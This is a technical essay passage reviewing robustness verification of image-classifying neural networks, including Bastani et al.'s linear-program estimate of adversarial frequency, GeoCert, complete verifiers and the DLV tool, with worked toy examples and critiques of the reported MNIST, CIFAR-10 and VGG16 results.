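Goodfellow and colleagues also found that as ε increased along the chosen direction, the wrong labels filled long continuous stretches, which supports the linear account over the picture of isolated points. Their explanation of transfer has some support too. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain every mistake.

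The attack took so little computation that the researchers could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Training on these examples reduced the maxout network's error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. This result shows improvement against that attack, but it doesn't establish a radius around an input within which the network's label is certain to stay the same.

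### A specification that does not define a car

Nobody can write a formula over pixels that picks out the pictures containing a car. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced DLV, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) identified this as the main difficulty with image classification, because the ideal standard is the label a person would give. The traditional alternative is the classifier's risk, the probability that it mislabels an image drawn from the distribution of inputs. Risk is an average, so even a very low value does not prove that any particular decision is correct.

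The 2013 experiments suggested a requirement that can be stated without defining what a car is. A person has already labeled the image x* as a car. If changes of size epsilon or less are too small to alter what a person sees, then every image in the epsilon-ball around x* also shows a car, so one human label covers infinitely many images. The requirement is that the network give all of these images the same label as x*, which is called local robustness at x*.

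Someone still has to use human judgement to choose epsilon. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explicitly assume that the user supplies a region in which all the images have the same true class. If the region is too large, it may include images that show something else, and a network would be right to label those differently. Goodfellow and colleagues had given two different reasons for choosing a radius. For photographs, they argued that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of the stored image. For MNIST, they allowed 0.25 because each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits.

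The requirement was also worth checking because accurate networks failed it. Anyone could have stated it before 2013, but low test error might have seemed good evidence that networks already met it for any perturbation too small to notice.

### The attacker's minimum and the verifier's question

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the nearest image with a chosen label l. Repeating the search for every label except the network's own, and keeping the shortest distance, gives the nearest image with any different label. Hein and Andriushchenko write this as a single problem. If c is the label the network gives to x, and f_c and f_j are the scores of labels c and j, they

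minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for some j ≠ c, with x + δ a valid image.

The minimum is the pointwise robustness rho, measured over valid images only. Because a tie counts as a change of label here, local robustness holds at radius epsilon exactly when the minimum is greater than epsilon.

Computing the minimum therefore answers the verifier's yes-or-no question, by comparing it with the radius in question. A complete verifier can also be used to find the minimum to any desired precision. Given a known adversarial example at distance d, the verifier checks whether the label stays constant within d/2. A proof shows that the minimum lies between d/2 and d, while a counterexample shows that it is at most d/2. Repeating the check at the midpoint of the remaining interval at least halves that interval each time.

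In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues ran this search with Reluplex, the complete verifier that Katz and colleagues had used on the ACAS Xu networks. They tried to turn each of ten MNIST images into each of the nine other digits, which made 90 searches. The network was tiny, with 24 neurons in each layer and fewer than 100 hidden neurons. An attack supplied the starting distance, and the search stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.001. From a starting distance of 0.042, this takes at most six queries.

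Under the L-infinity norm, 38 of the 90 searches finished. In these, the attack had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, close to the proven minimum's average of 0.038, at least on a network this small. In many individual cases, however, the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent lower than the distance the attack found, because following the gradient had led the attack to a local minimum instead of the global one.

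The two sides must use the same norm for their answers to match. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 distance, while Reluplex handles L-infinity directly. Bastani and colleagues treat their rho as a formal version of the 2013 problem. They describe that problem as using L-infinity, although the original formula uses L2. Switching norms makes little difference to the logic, but it changes which image counts as nearest.

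The equivalence does not make the verifier's question easier to answer. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Reluplex could take a few hours on a single data point for a network with 300 hidden neurons. AlexNet has hundreds of thousands, so researchers had to approximate the minimum for networks of practical size.

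## Bastani et al. 2016: estimating robustness with a linear program

A ReLU network can have an enormous number of linear regions, but each one is easy to search. Bastani and colleagues therefore searched only the region containing the original image and used the nearest adversarial example there as an estimate of the nearest one anywhere. They found it by solving a linear program (LP), which took seconds even for a 23-layer classifier of colour photographs.

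Bastani and colleagues wanted a fair way to compare networks. Researchers at the time usually trained a network on the examples that one attack produced and then tested it with the same attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with their maxout network. Bastani and colleagues suspected that such a network could overfit to the attack, learning to resist its examples while other adversarial examples remained just as close to the original inputs. They proposed instead to measure the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, which does not depend on any attack.

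### From one image to a test set

Pointwise robustness is a distance for a single image. Bastani and colleagues measured it in the L-infinity norm and split it by label. If ℓ* is the label that the network f gives x*, then

ρ(f, x*) = min { ρ(f, x*, ℓ) : ℓ ≠ ℓ* },

ρ(f, x*, ℓ) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f(x) = ℓ for some x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The second line is the distance to the nearest input with one particular wrong label ℓ.

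To describe a whole network, they considered an image x* drawn at random from the distribution of inputs, and a threshold ε within which no adversarial example ought to exist. The adversarial frequency is the probability that one does exist there:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x*) ≤ ε].

The adversarial severity is the average distance for the images that fail:

μ(f, ε) = E[ρ(f, x*) | ρ(f, x*) ≤ ε].

On a test set, the frequency becomes the share of images that fail, and the severity becomes an average over those images. A low severity figure is bad because it means the adversarial examples are very close to the originals.

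One of the reviewers of Bastani and colleagues pointed out that severity can look worse even when no image has become easier to attack. Take four images with distances of 2, 18, 30 and 40, and a threshold of 20. Two of them fail, so the frequency is 50 per cent and the severity is 10. If retraining moves the second distance from 18 to 25 and leaves the others alone, the frequency halves, but the severity falls to 2, which is a much worse score. The reviewer proposed averaging over all images and counting those beyond the threshold as zero. But a network with no adversarial examples within the threshold would then score zero, the same as a network whose images all lay exactly on a boundary. Averaging the smaller of ρ and ε over all images would avoid both problems.

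Another reviewer thought the full distribution of distances was more informative than either statistic, and the paper does plot it. Bastani and colleagues considered frequency the more important of the two, and a short summary they wrote later defines only frequency.

### Writing the network as constraints

Computing ρ exactly means finding the closest input that satisfies a list of conditions. Bastani and colleagues gave every intermediate value in the network its own variable and wrote conditions relating them. Let v be the input to a ReLU and h its output.

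- Each neuron of a linear layer contributes an equality, v = w·h′ + b, where h′ lists the previous layer's outputs, w the neuron's weights and b its bias.
- Each ReLU contributes an either-or: (v < 0 and h = 0) or (v ≥ 0 and h = v).
- The output must have label ℓ, so the score of ℓ must be at least as high as every other score.

Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, are linear, so linear equations can describe them. Max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several numbers, also require either-or constraints. Except when labels tie for the highest score, an input x satisfies all the constraints exactly when the network gives it the label ℓ.

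The distance can also be expressed linearly, by adding a variable t, requiring −t ≤ x_i − x*_i ≤ t for every pixel i, and minimising t. The smallest possible t is the L-infinity distance from x* to the nearest input with label ℓ.

The constraints in this problem are all linear, but some are joined by "or". An LP solver needs a convex set of candidates, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and joining constraints with "or" can make the set non-convex. For example, the points (1, −3) and (−3, 1) both satisfy "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", but the point halfway between them, (−1, −1), does not. Trying every combination of ReLU branches would give the exact answer but could require solving exponentially many linear programs, so Bastani and colleagues looked for an approximation.

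### Keeping one branch of every ReLU

Their approximation, which they named convex restriction, removes each "or" by deleting one of its two branches. The original image decides which. Run the network on x*, note the number v* that enters each ReLU, and keep the branch that x* itself satisfies:

- if v* ≤ 0, require v ≤ 0 and h = 0;
- if v* > 0, require v ≥ 0 and h = v.

The formula in the published paper swaps the two outputs, giving h = v in the first case and h = 0 in the second. Read literally, it describes min(0, z) instead of the ReLU, max(0, z). A reviewer noticed that something in the formula was switched, but the error was not corrected before publication. It is probably only a slip in the write-up, because the unrestricted constraint printed just above is correct.

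The inequalities v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0 restrict x to the linear region around x*, where every ReLU stays in the state it has at x*. The constraints are then all linear equalities and inequalities, so the problem is an LP.

On the toy network from the first section, with x* = 0, the first ReLU receives −1 and is off, while the second receives 4 and is on. A's score is therefore x + 4 and B's is 1, and the LP is

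minimise |x| subject to x − 1 ≤ 0, x + 4 ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ x + 4.

The first two conditions limit the search to the region from −4 to 1. The third requires B to score at least as high as A, which means x ≤ −3. The solution is x = −3, at distance 3. The label also changes at x = 2, which is nearer, but the LP excludes that point because the region ends at 1.

The LP can also fail to return any distance. The network labels x* = −5 as B, and for every x below −4 it scores B at 1 and A at 0. No input in that region has the label A, so the LP has no solution, even though the label changes at x = −3, only 2 away from x*.

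Bastani and colleagues justified searching only the region where the network is exactly linear by citing Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly. One of the paper's reviewers objected that a network may behave approximately linearly over a much larger area than the one where it is exactly linear. Another noted that adversarial changes still work when multiplied by a fairly large constant, which can carry them well outside the region. I think the reviewers' point is logically sound, because near-linearity is a reason to follow a promising direction but not a reason to stop where the first ReLU switches.

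The LP still found many adversarial examples under this restriction, as the results below show. The nearest edge of a region may be very close to the image, but a region with hundreds of dimensions can extend much further in other directions, and the LP can search all of them.

### Two shortcuts

An LP for a large network has at least one inequality per ReLU, and most of them turn out not to matter. In an illustration with eight hidden neurons, Bastani and colleagues note that only two of the eight inequalities actually shape the region around the chosen point. They took advantage of this by adding constraints lazily:

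1. Solve the LP with the equalities alone.
2. Check the solution against all the inequalities.
3. If it violates some, add those and solve again. If it violates none, stop.

The procedure gives the same answer as the full LP. Leaving out constraints never raises the minimum, so a solution that satisfies all of them anyway must be optimal. In the worst case, the procedure adds every constraint. On the toy network, it starts with x = 0, which violates the condition that B scores at least as high as A. Adding that condition gives x = −3, which lies inside the region, so the two inequalities that define the region are never added. For an MNIST classifier, the time per image fell from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

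Bastani and colleagues' other shortcut was to search only for the label with the second-highest score at x*. Finding ρ for a ten-label classifier would take nine searches, one for each wrong label. The runner-up is a sensible guess, but another label's boundary may be closer. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 points and gains 1 point on the top label for each unit of distance, while the third-ranked label trails by 3 points and gains 3. The runner-up draws level at distance 2 and the third-ranked label at distance 1, so searching only for the runner-up returns twice the true distance.

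### An estimate that is never too low

Both the restriction and the single target label remove candidates from the search, and neither adds any. The minimum over fewer candidates can only be the same or larger. If ρ̂ is the LP's estimate, then

ρ̂(f, x*) ≥ ρ(f, x*),

and on any given set of images the estimated frequency is at most the true one. Severity can err in either direction. With true distances of 5 and 19 and a threshold of 20, the severity is 12. If the LP estimates the distances as 6 and 25, the second image drops out and the estimated severity is 6.

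The LP is therefore an attack. If it returns a distance of 25, the label may still change at a distance of 10, so even an exact solution to the LP cannot prove local robustness at any radius.

A convex relaxation also replaces the two cases of each ReLU with a convex constraint, but it enlarges the set of candidates instead of shrinking it, so its minimum is at most the true distance. The range calculation in the first section is a crude relaxation of this kind. On the toy network, it can prove that the label stays A at any radius below 1.33, because its lower bound on A's score stays above its upper bound on B's until the radius reaches 1.33.

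Readers have confused restriction with relaxation. One reviewer of the paper called the method a convex relaxation, and another asked whether deleting branches changed the answer. Bastani and colleagues described restriction as in some sense the opposite of relaxation.

A single linear region can also be used to prove robustness, but with a different calculation. The network is linear inside the region, so it is easy to compute the distance from x* to the region's nearest edge and to the nearest point in the region where the label changes. The label cannot change within the shorter of these two distances. In the toy network the distances are 1 and 3, so the guaranteed radius is 1.

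*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) turned this idea into an exact method, GeoCert, which searches outward from the image's own region. It keeps a list of the edges it has reached, sorted by distance from x*, and repeatedly takes the nearest. If that edge leads into another linear region with the same label, GeoCert adds the new region's edges to the list. If the label changes at that edge, the edge's distance from x* is ρ. On the toy network, the first edge is at x = 1. After crossing it, GeoCert finds a change of label at x = 2, which is now the nearest edge on the list, so it returns 2.

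| Method on the toy network at x* = 0 | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest edge of x*'s own region | 1 | ρ is at least 1 |
| Relaxation with ranges | 1.33 | ρ is at least 1.33 |
| GeoCert | 2 | ρ is exactly 2 |
| LP restricted to x*'s own region | 3 | ρ is at most 3 |

Jordan and colleagues can stop their search early and still have a valid lower bound, which rises as the search goes on. In the worst case, though, their search must cross exponentially many regions. The LP avoids this by searching only the first region.

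### What the LP found on MNIST

Bastani and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a convolutional network for handwritten digits, which they modified to use ReLUs. They set the threshold at 20 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, or about 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. For comparison, they ran the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues, aimed at the same runner-up label. Each method took about 1.5 seconds per image.

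The LP found adversarial examples within the threshold for 7.15 per cent of the test images, and L-BFGS found them for 1.32 per cent. The fast gradient sign method, which moved every pixel by 20, found adversarial examples for only one of the 10,000 test images and four of the 60,000 training images, so using that attack alone would have made LeNet seem almost perfectly robust.

They then retrained two versions of LeNet, one with L-BFGS examples and the other with LP examples. In each round, they computed an adversarial example for every original training image, added these to the training set, and continued training at a reduced learning rate. The table gives the results after two rounds.

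| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by LP | Severity by LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| Retrained on LP examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 11.7 |

The two searches disagree about which retrained network is better. By L-BFGS, training on L-BFGS examples removed a quarter of the failures and produced the more robust network. By the LP, the same training removed only 2.5 per cent of the failures, while training on LP examples removed 30 per cent. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the first network had overfitted to L-BFGS. (The severity column also shows the quirk described above: the network with the fewest failures has the worst severity.)

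A reviewer objected that Bastani and colleagues were doing what they criticised, since they also used their own algorithm to measure ρ. For a single network, this objection has a good answer. Both searches can only overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the search that finds more adversarial examples within the threshold is more accurate, which makes 7.15 per cent a better estimate than 1.32 per cent.

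The objection has more force for comparisons between networks. The LP figures imply that the true frequency on the test images is at least 6.97 per cent for the network trained on L-BFGS examples, and at least 5.03 per cent for the one trained on LP examples. The second network could still be less robust, because training on LP examples might have removed adversarial examples from the linear regions around the images but left those outside, which the LP does not search.

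The best evidence against this is how each network did on the search it had not trained on. Training on LP examples cut the L-BFGS frequency by 15 per cent, while training on L-BFGS examples cut the LP frequency by 2.5 per cent. In a test set of 10,000, those cuts amount to 20 and 18 images, so the LP's advantage is small. The table also gives only one network for each setting, so differences this small could come from chance in training. The experiment is strong evidence that L-BFGS missed most of the adversarial examples near these images, but weaker evidence that LP training gave real protection.

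### Different confidence margins

The retrained networks also differed in the margin by which their adversarial examples had to be misclassified. MNIST pixels are whole numbers, so Bastani and colleagues had to round each altered image, and an example that only just crosses the boundary often returns to the correct label after rounding. To prevent this, they required the wrong label to outscore every other label by a set margin. The margin was 3.0 for the LP examples used in retraining, but only 0.15 for L-BFGS, because that search found far fewer examples with a larger one. Even with this margin, 8.3 per cent of the L-BFGS examples on the training set failed after rounding.

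If a softmax, the usual final step, converts the scores to probabilities, a lead of 3.0 makes the wrong label about 20 times as probable as the next most probable label, while a lead of 0.15 makes it only about 1.2 times as probable. The LP examples therefore lay much deeper inside the wrong class. Training on them may have pushed the boundary further away for that reason alone, regardless of the search method. Retraining on LP examples with a margin of 0.15 would have separated the effect of the margin from that of the search method.

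The margins do not explain why the LP found more adversarial examples in the original LeNet. If the LP had to meet the 3.0 margin during measurement, its task was harder than that of L-BFGS. If it had no margin to meet, its task was easier by only 0.15.

### A less encouraging result on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cars, trucks and birds. Bastani and colleagues applied the LP to the 23-layer network-in-network classifier mentioned earlier, which was right on 91.31 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images. Each estimate took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor.

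The LP found adversarial examples within the threshold of 20 for 61.5 per cent of the images, at an average distance of 2.82. In one of them, changing each colour value by at most 3 grey levels changed the network's label from "automobile" to "truck". One round of retraining on LP examples lowered this frequency to 59.6 per cent and raised the average distance to 3.88. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 90.35 per cent, so the network made about 11 per cent more mistakes on them.

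Bastani and colleagues accepted that the network remained very prone to adversarial examples and that a real improvement would need new techniques. They did not report an L-BFGS figure for CIFAR-10, so this experiment does not show whether the LP's advantage on digits extends to photographs. The 61.5 per cent figure still demonstrates the network's failure without a comparison, because the true frequency can only be higher.

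### The same statistics with complete verifiers

Researchers now more often report the complement of adversarial frequency, usually called robust accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the fraction of inputs that a complete verifier certifies as robust, using the same radius for every image.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness distributions in neural network verification*, returned to measuring a distance for every image. Their "critical ε" is the largest radius at which the label provably stays correct, which is effectively ρ for a correctly classified image. To find it, they searched among 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399, using a variant of Carlini and colleagues' halving search that tests two radii at once. A proof at the larger radius also covers the smaller one, and a counterexample at the smaller radius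 also applies to the larger one, so the program can cancel the other query.

They applied this to 12 MNIST networks, using up to 100 training images and 100 test images for each. A training image took about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time on average, with a limit of one hour per query. The comparison with the LP's 1.5 seconds is rough because the networks and machines differ from those of 2016, but it gives an idea of how much computation a proof takes. For 2.6 per cent of the 2,301 combinations of network and image, a time-out or other error left the distance less precise than the spacing of the radii allowed.

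The choice of radius can change which network appears more robust. At a radius of 0.012, which is common in the literature, a network called net was robust on 100 per cent of its correctly classified training images and a network called relu_4_1024 on 93 per cent. At 0.04, the figures were 49 per cent for net and 66 per cent for relu_4_1024. Because a single frequency depends on the radius, Bosman and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of distances, as the reviewer had in 2016.

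For 11 of the 12 networks, they could not reject the hypothesis that the distances follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They also found no significant difference between training and test images. If both findings hold up, a modest sample of images would be enough to estimate the frequency at any radius. But with at most 100 images in each group, the statistical test could easily miss a moderate difference. The distances also often did not follow a log-normal distribution for networks with other training methods or architectures.

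Bosman and colleagues cite the 2016 paper among methods for assuring robustness within a given radius. Solving the paper's exact constraint system would provide that assurance, but its reported results come from a linear program that does not guarantee robustness.

Time-outs now cause most of the uncertainty in these statistics. When a verifier times out at some radii, it can only narrow an image's true distance to a range. The frequency at a given threshold is then at least the share of images with a counterexample within that threshold, and at most the share without a proof of robustness for it. The LP and L-BFGS could supply only the lower bound.

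Some recent work tries to narrow the gap by making verification faster. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) analyses the epsilon-balls of several images as a group, because designers care about many balls, not just one. *FocusBranch* (2026) addresses a different kind of change, in which a few pixels can take any value while the rest stay fixed. With time limits of half an hour for most networks, it verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidate cases, including 99.8 per cent of those where three pixels could change and 86.6 per cent of those where five could.

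Robustness under L-infinity remains much harder to verify for photographs than for digits. Bosman and colleagues also tested a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, using a verifier that had won the annual competition three times and allowing it an hour per query. For 30 per cent of the test images, the verifier could not determine whether the network was robust at any radius. After adversarial training with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps, the share rose to 62 per cent.

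## DLV 2016: exhaustive search carried through the layers

Bastani and colleagues' linear program could find adversarial examples but could not rule them out. Later in 2016, Huang and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a method meant to do both. It tests a finite set of points in the region around an image, then repeats the search with finer steps in the network's hidden layers. They built it into a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification) and ran it on classifiers with up to 138 million parameters.

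The theorems behind DLV give conditions under which a search that finds no adversarial example proves that none exists in the region searched. DLV's developers relaxed most of these conditions to make the tool fast enough for images, so the theorems mostly don't apply to the reported results.

### Safety of one decision

Huang and colleagues define safety for a single decision, the label a network gives one image x. The decision is safe if every point in a user-supplied region η around x gets the same label. This is local robustness when η is an epsilon-ball.

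In DLV the region can also lie in a hidden layer. The first k layers turn x into a list of numbers, its activations at layer k, and the region η_k is a set of similar lists. Feeding any list in η_k through the remaining layers gives its label. Huang and colleagues chose to work in hidden layers because researchers think deep networks gradually turn images into a form in which the classes are easier to separate.

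A region in a hidden layer is harder to justify. Huang and colleagues assume that a human observer would consider all the activations in η_k close enough to those of x to deserve the same label. People can judge this for two pictures, but hardly for two lists of 21,632 activations, the size of the first layer in the MNIST network that Huang and colleagues tested.

### Manipulations and ladders

A region can contain infinitely many points, so the search moves through it in steps called manipulations. A manipulation changes some of the numbers in the list, for example by adding 1 to the third and subtracting 1 from the seventh. In principle, a manipulation could represent a scratch or a new camera angle, but in DLV each selected number goes up by a fixed amount, goes down by the same amount, or stays the same.

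The start and end of a manipulation are opposite corners of a box. The search tests the label only at these two corners, but in the theory the whole box counts toward how much of the region the steps have covered. The boxes of the manipulations available at each point must together surround that point.

A ladder is a chain of manipulations. It starts at x, applies one manipulation, applies another to the result, and continues until the next step would leave the region. The set of ladders must meet two conditions:

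- It is complete if, at every point a ladder reaches, each available manipulation continues some ladder.
- It is covering if the boxes of all the steps together cover the region.

Huang and colleagues call a decision safe with respect to the manipulations if these conditions hold and the label never changes along any ladder.

The toy network from the first section shows why the covering condition matters. At x* = 0 the label is A, and it changes to B at x = 2. In the region from −2.5 to 2.5, a search in steps of 1.5 tests only −1.5, 0 and 1.5, since another step either way would leave the region. All three points have the label A, but the steps cover only the stretch from −1.5 to 1.5, so the search can't rule out a different label in the rest of the region. Steps of 0.75 reach 2.25, where A scores 6.25 and B scores 7.25. This is a genuine counterexample, even though these steps don't cover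 the whole region either. DLV avoids gaps at the edges by making the region a whole number of steps wide in each direction.

### When an empty search is a proof

Theorem 1 covers the easy direction. If every point in the region has the same label, the label cannot change along any ladder, whatever the manipulations, so a label change along a ladder shows that the region is unsafe.

For verification, a search that finds no change of label must guarantee that the whole region is safe. Theorem 2 proves this when the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if no finer step leads to a point in its box whose label differs from the labels at both ends. Checking the two ends is then enough to detect any change of label inside the box.

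The toy network also shows how the search can miss a label change when its steps are not minimal. At x* = −4 the label is B. If the region runs from −11 to 3 and the steps are 7 long, the search tests −11, −4 and 3. All three have the label B, and the boxes cover the whole region, but every point strictly between −3 and 2 has the label A. The step from −4 to 3 is not minimal because it jumps over these points. Steps of 3.5 would have landed on −0.5 and found the change.

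In general, one can't tell whether a step is minimal without knowing the labels inside its box, which the search is supposed to find out. Digital images avoid this problem because their pixel values are whole numbers. No image lies between two that differ by one grey level in one pixel, so that step is always minimal. Huang and colleagues describe a search in unit steps as exhaustive but impractical. Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can keep its value or move by one level in at least one direction, so at least 2^784 images, or about 10^236, lie within a single grey level of any digit.

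### Carrying the search into deeper layers

Since minimal steps are out of reach, Huang and colleagues make the steps finer from one layer to the next. If a step in layer k − 1 goes from a to b, passing both points through layer k gives two new points, a′ and b′. The step is refinable if a chain of layer-k steps leads from a′ to b′. The search in layer k then tests a′, b′ and usually some points between them.

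By Theorem 3, if every step in layer k − 1 is refinable in this way, then safety with respect to the manipulations at layer k implies the same kind of safety at layer k − 1. A search at layer k can therefore find changes that a search at layer k − 1 missed, but not the reverse.

When mapped back one layer, the region in layer k must also contain the region in layer k − 1. Then, if every point in the deeper region is safe, so is every point in the shallower one. A full proof would start with a minimal-step search that finds no unsafe point at some layer, use Theorem 2 to extend the result to that layer's whole region, and then work back to the region around the image.

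The algorithm does the following at each layer, beginning at a layer the user chooses:

1. Choose a region that covers the previous layer's region when mapped back.
2. Choose manipulations that refine those of the previous layer.
3. Search the ladders for a change of label. If there is none, report that the decision is safe for this region and these manipulations, and move on to the next layer. If there is one, stop.

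The search ends at the output layer if it has found no misclassification by then.

DLV uses Z3, an SMT solver, for three jobs. The first, in step 1, is to check whether every point of the previous region lies inside the new region when mapped back. If not, DLV enlarges the new region and repeats the check. The second, in step 2, is to check whether, for every point and every step in the previous layer, some chain of new steps comes close enough to the same result. DLV adjusts the step size and the length of the chain until this condition holds.

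In step 3, DLV uses Z3 to map activations back to an image. Z3 searches for activations in layer k − 1 that produce the given ones in layer k, then does the same for layer k − 2, and so on down to the pixels. A ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so there may be several solutions. DLV can use any of them, because they all lead to the same activations and therefore the same label. It then runs the network on the resulting image to get that label. If Z3 finds no earlier activations at some layer, no image corresponds to the point and DLV discards it.

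This division of labour allows DLV to handle large networks. Z3 works on one layer at a time, or two when one of them is a max-pooling layer, and the network itself computes the labels. Huang and colleagues count 630,016 ReLUs in their MNIST network and doubt that methods such as Reluplex, which encode a whole network as constraints, could scale that far.

### How DLV narrows the search

Even one layer has too many dimensions to search in full, so DLV searches only some of them. In the starting layer, it selects the activations furthest from the layer's average, up to a number the user sets. Huang and colleagues reason that these extreme activations represent the most explicit knowledge about the image, and that changing them is more likely to change the label. All other activations in that layer keep the values they have for x. In each deeper layer, DLV selects one activation for each one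 selected in the layer before, choosing the most extreme of those that the earlier activation affects.

DLV then divides the selected dimensions into groups called features, which had five dimensions each in the image experiments. Each dimension can move up, move down or stay unchanged, so 40 dimensions searched together have 3^40 one-step combinations, or about 10^19. Splitting them into eight features leaves 3^5 = 243 combinations per feature, or 1,944 in total.

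This saving depends on the assumption that features are independent, so that DLV can change them one at a time and in any order. Suppose label A leads label B by 3 points, and changing either of two features reduces the lead by 2. The label changes only if both features change, so searching each feature separately would miss it. DLV changes features in sequence, so it tries some joint changes, but only those along the paths it follows.

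Huang and colleagues list two search options for DLV. Single-path search is a heuristic that uses one fixed order of features. Multi-path search is meant to cover every order, but eight features already have 40,320 orders. In practice, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples paths at random and concentrates on promising ones. This method is certain to find the best path only in the limit of infinite sampling.

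DLV also loosens the refinement condition by letting a chain of new steps come within a set precision of the target, because exact refinement tended to produce very small steps and an unacceptable amount of computation. For all the image networks, this precision was 1.0, equal to the step size in the starting layer. Theorem 3 assumes exact refinement and does not cover this approximate version.

### A class change that only the finer search found

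Huang and colleagues first demonstrated DLV on a network with two inputs, which classifies points as above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and is more than 99 per cent accurate. They searched a region extending 1.0 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11), in steps of 1.0. The search tested nine points: the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. All nine had the same label, although the curve passed through the region and some of the points between them had the other label.

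The steps covered this region exactly, but the search failed because they were not minimal. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, selected two of its 20 neurons, and chose finer steps there. When it mapped the new test points back to the input, one had the other label.

The example shows that refinement can correct a mistaken "safe" report. It does not show that the search needed the hidden layer, because smaller steps at the input might have found the same change. A "safe" report for a single layer applies only to the manipulations considered. Here, DLV had correctly found the decision safe with respect to the nine-point manipulations, even though the region was unsafe.

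### Results on images

For MNIST, Huang and colleagues used a 12-layer convolutional network with more than 99 per cent accuracy. They started the search in the first hidden layer, where they let at most 150 of the 21,632 activations change, each by 1 in either direction. For most images, DLV changed the label by altering no more than 100 activations, and for some by altering fewer than 30. Finding a label change took up to several minutes on a laptop.

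They also ran the tool on images with a limit of 40 activations, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. It worked through every layer to the output and reported the decisions safe. The layer's 21,632 activations match 32 × 26 × 26, which is what 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels would produce from a 28-by-28 image. If that is the design, one pixel away from the edge feeds into 288 activations. A region in which only 40 activations can change would then not cover even every small change to a single pixel, so the "safe" report would give no lower bound on the pointwise robustness rho.

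In one CIFAR-10 example, the picture stayed safe as the limit rose from 25 to 125 activations, but at 145 the search found a changed version that the network classified as a truck. With a limit of 500, finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes per image. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people could see the changes. Such examples still expose mistakes if the object remains recognisable, but the changes reported in 2013 were imperceptible.

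The largest network was VGG16, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The search began in its second layer, which has 3,211,264 activations, and could change up to 20,000 of them, or 0.6 per cent. DLV altered 6,346 activations to change the classification of one street sign to "bird house". For another street sign, Huang and colleagues write in the text that DLV reported the image safe, but their caption more accurately describes it as unable to find an adversarial example.

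DLV used multi-path search on German traffic signs. In about 20 minutes, it altered an image of a stop sign, which the network had recognised with a confidence of 1.0, so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.79. It took only seconds to make the network classify a speed limit of 80 as a limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.99. These failures are the most convincing results in the paper because they are easy to confirm.

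### Comparison with two attacks

Huang and colleagues compared single-path DLV with two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), on 500 random MNIST images. JSMA uses the network's derivatives to choose a few pixels to change. The settings in the table limit the change per pixel for the fast gradient sign method (ε), the number of first-layer activations for DLV, and the change to each chosen pixel for JSMA (θ).

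| Method and setting | Images misclassified | Average L2 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, 75 activations | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, 150 activations | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, 450 activations | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
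| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The distances must be averages per pixel, since an ordinary L2 distance cannot exceed the L1 distance. Multiplying the L2 figures by 28 gives ordinary L2 distances of about 3 for JSMA and 7.6 for DLV with 450 activations. Each method's averages include only the images it caused the network to misclassify.

At the settings with the highest success rates, JSMA found the closest adversarial examples, followed by DLV and then the fast gradient sign method. JSMA and DLV took similar amounts of time, though JSMA needed about ten minutes per image to cover all ten classes and DLV needed one or two minutes in total.

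The failures matter more for a verifier. With 150 activations, DLV found no adversarial example for 21 per cent of the 500 images, or about 105. JSMA at θ = 0.4 failed on about five, so at least 100 images had an adversarial example that DLV missed. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the JSMA examples may lie outside the regions that DLV searched. But it does show that a DLV search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an image is robust.

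In one test, DLV's multi-path search and JSMA both made the network misclassify an image of a 7 as a 3. DLV did so with a smaller change to the image, at an average L2 distance of 0.14 compared with 0.17 for JSMA. Trying more paths can evidently find closer examples, but one image is too few to establish which method is generally better.

### Did DLV offer a guarantee?

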